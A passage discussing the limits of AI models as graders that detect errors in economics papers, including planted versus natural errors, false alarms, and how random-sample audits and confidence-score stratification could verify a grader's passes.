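Codex 5.6 Sol's 99% detection rate applies to papers with a single planted error of a type in the classification. Graders did worse when a paper contained several errors, and papers from an error-prone machine may well contain several. The 99% also doesn't account for false alarms, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured with an earlier model.

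Real errors can be much harder to find than planted ones. The economist Alexis Akira Toda asked several models to check four published papers in economic theory, each with an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. No model found a true error without substantial human guidance, according to Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026). The test was very small, predates the model that reached 99%, and used theory papers, which differ from policy evaluations.

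Experts could test the grader directly on the Zurich papers by checking a random sample of those it passed. If they checked 59 and found no errors, they could claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the passed papers contain an error. This claim would hold whether or not the 99% figure applies to natural errors.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had hoped to use a grader's confidence scores to identify papers that need no human review, but found the scores too poorly calibrated. The scores may still be useful for dividing the papers into groups before a random draw, as Choi and colleagues did with GPT-5.5's answers. Misleading scores would then make the estimate somewhat less precise, but experts would still check papers from every group.
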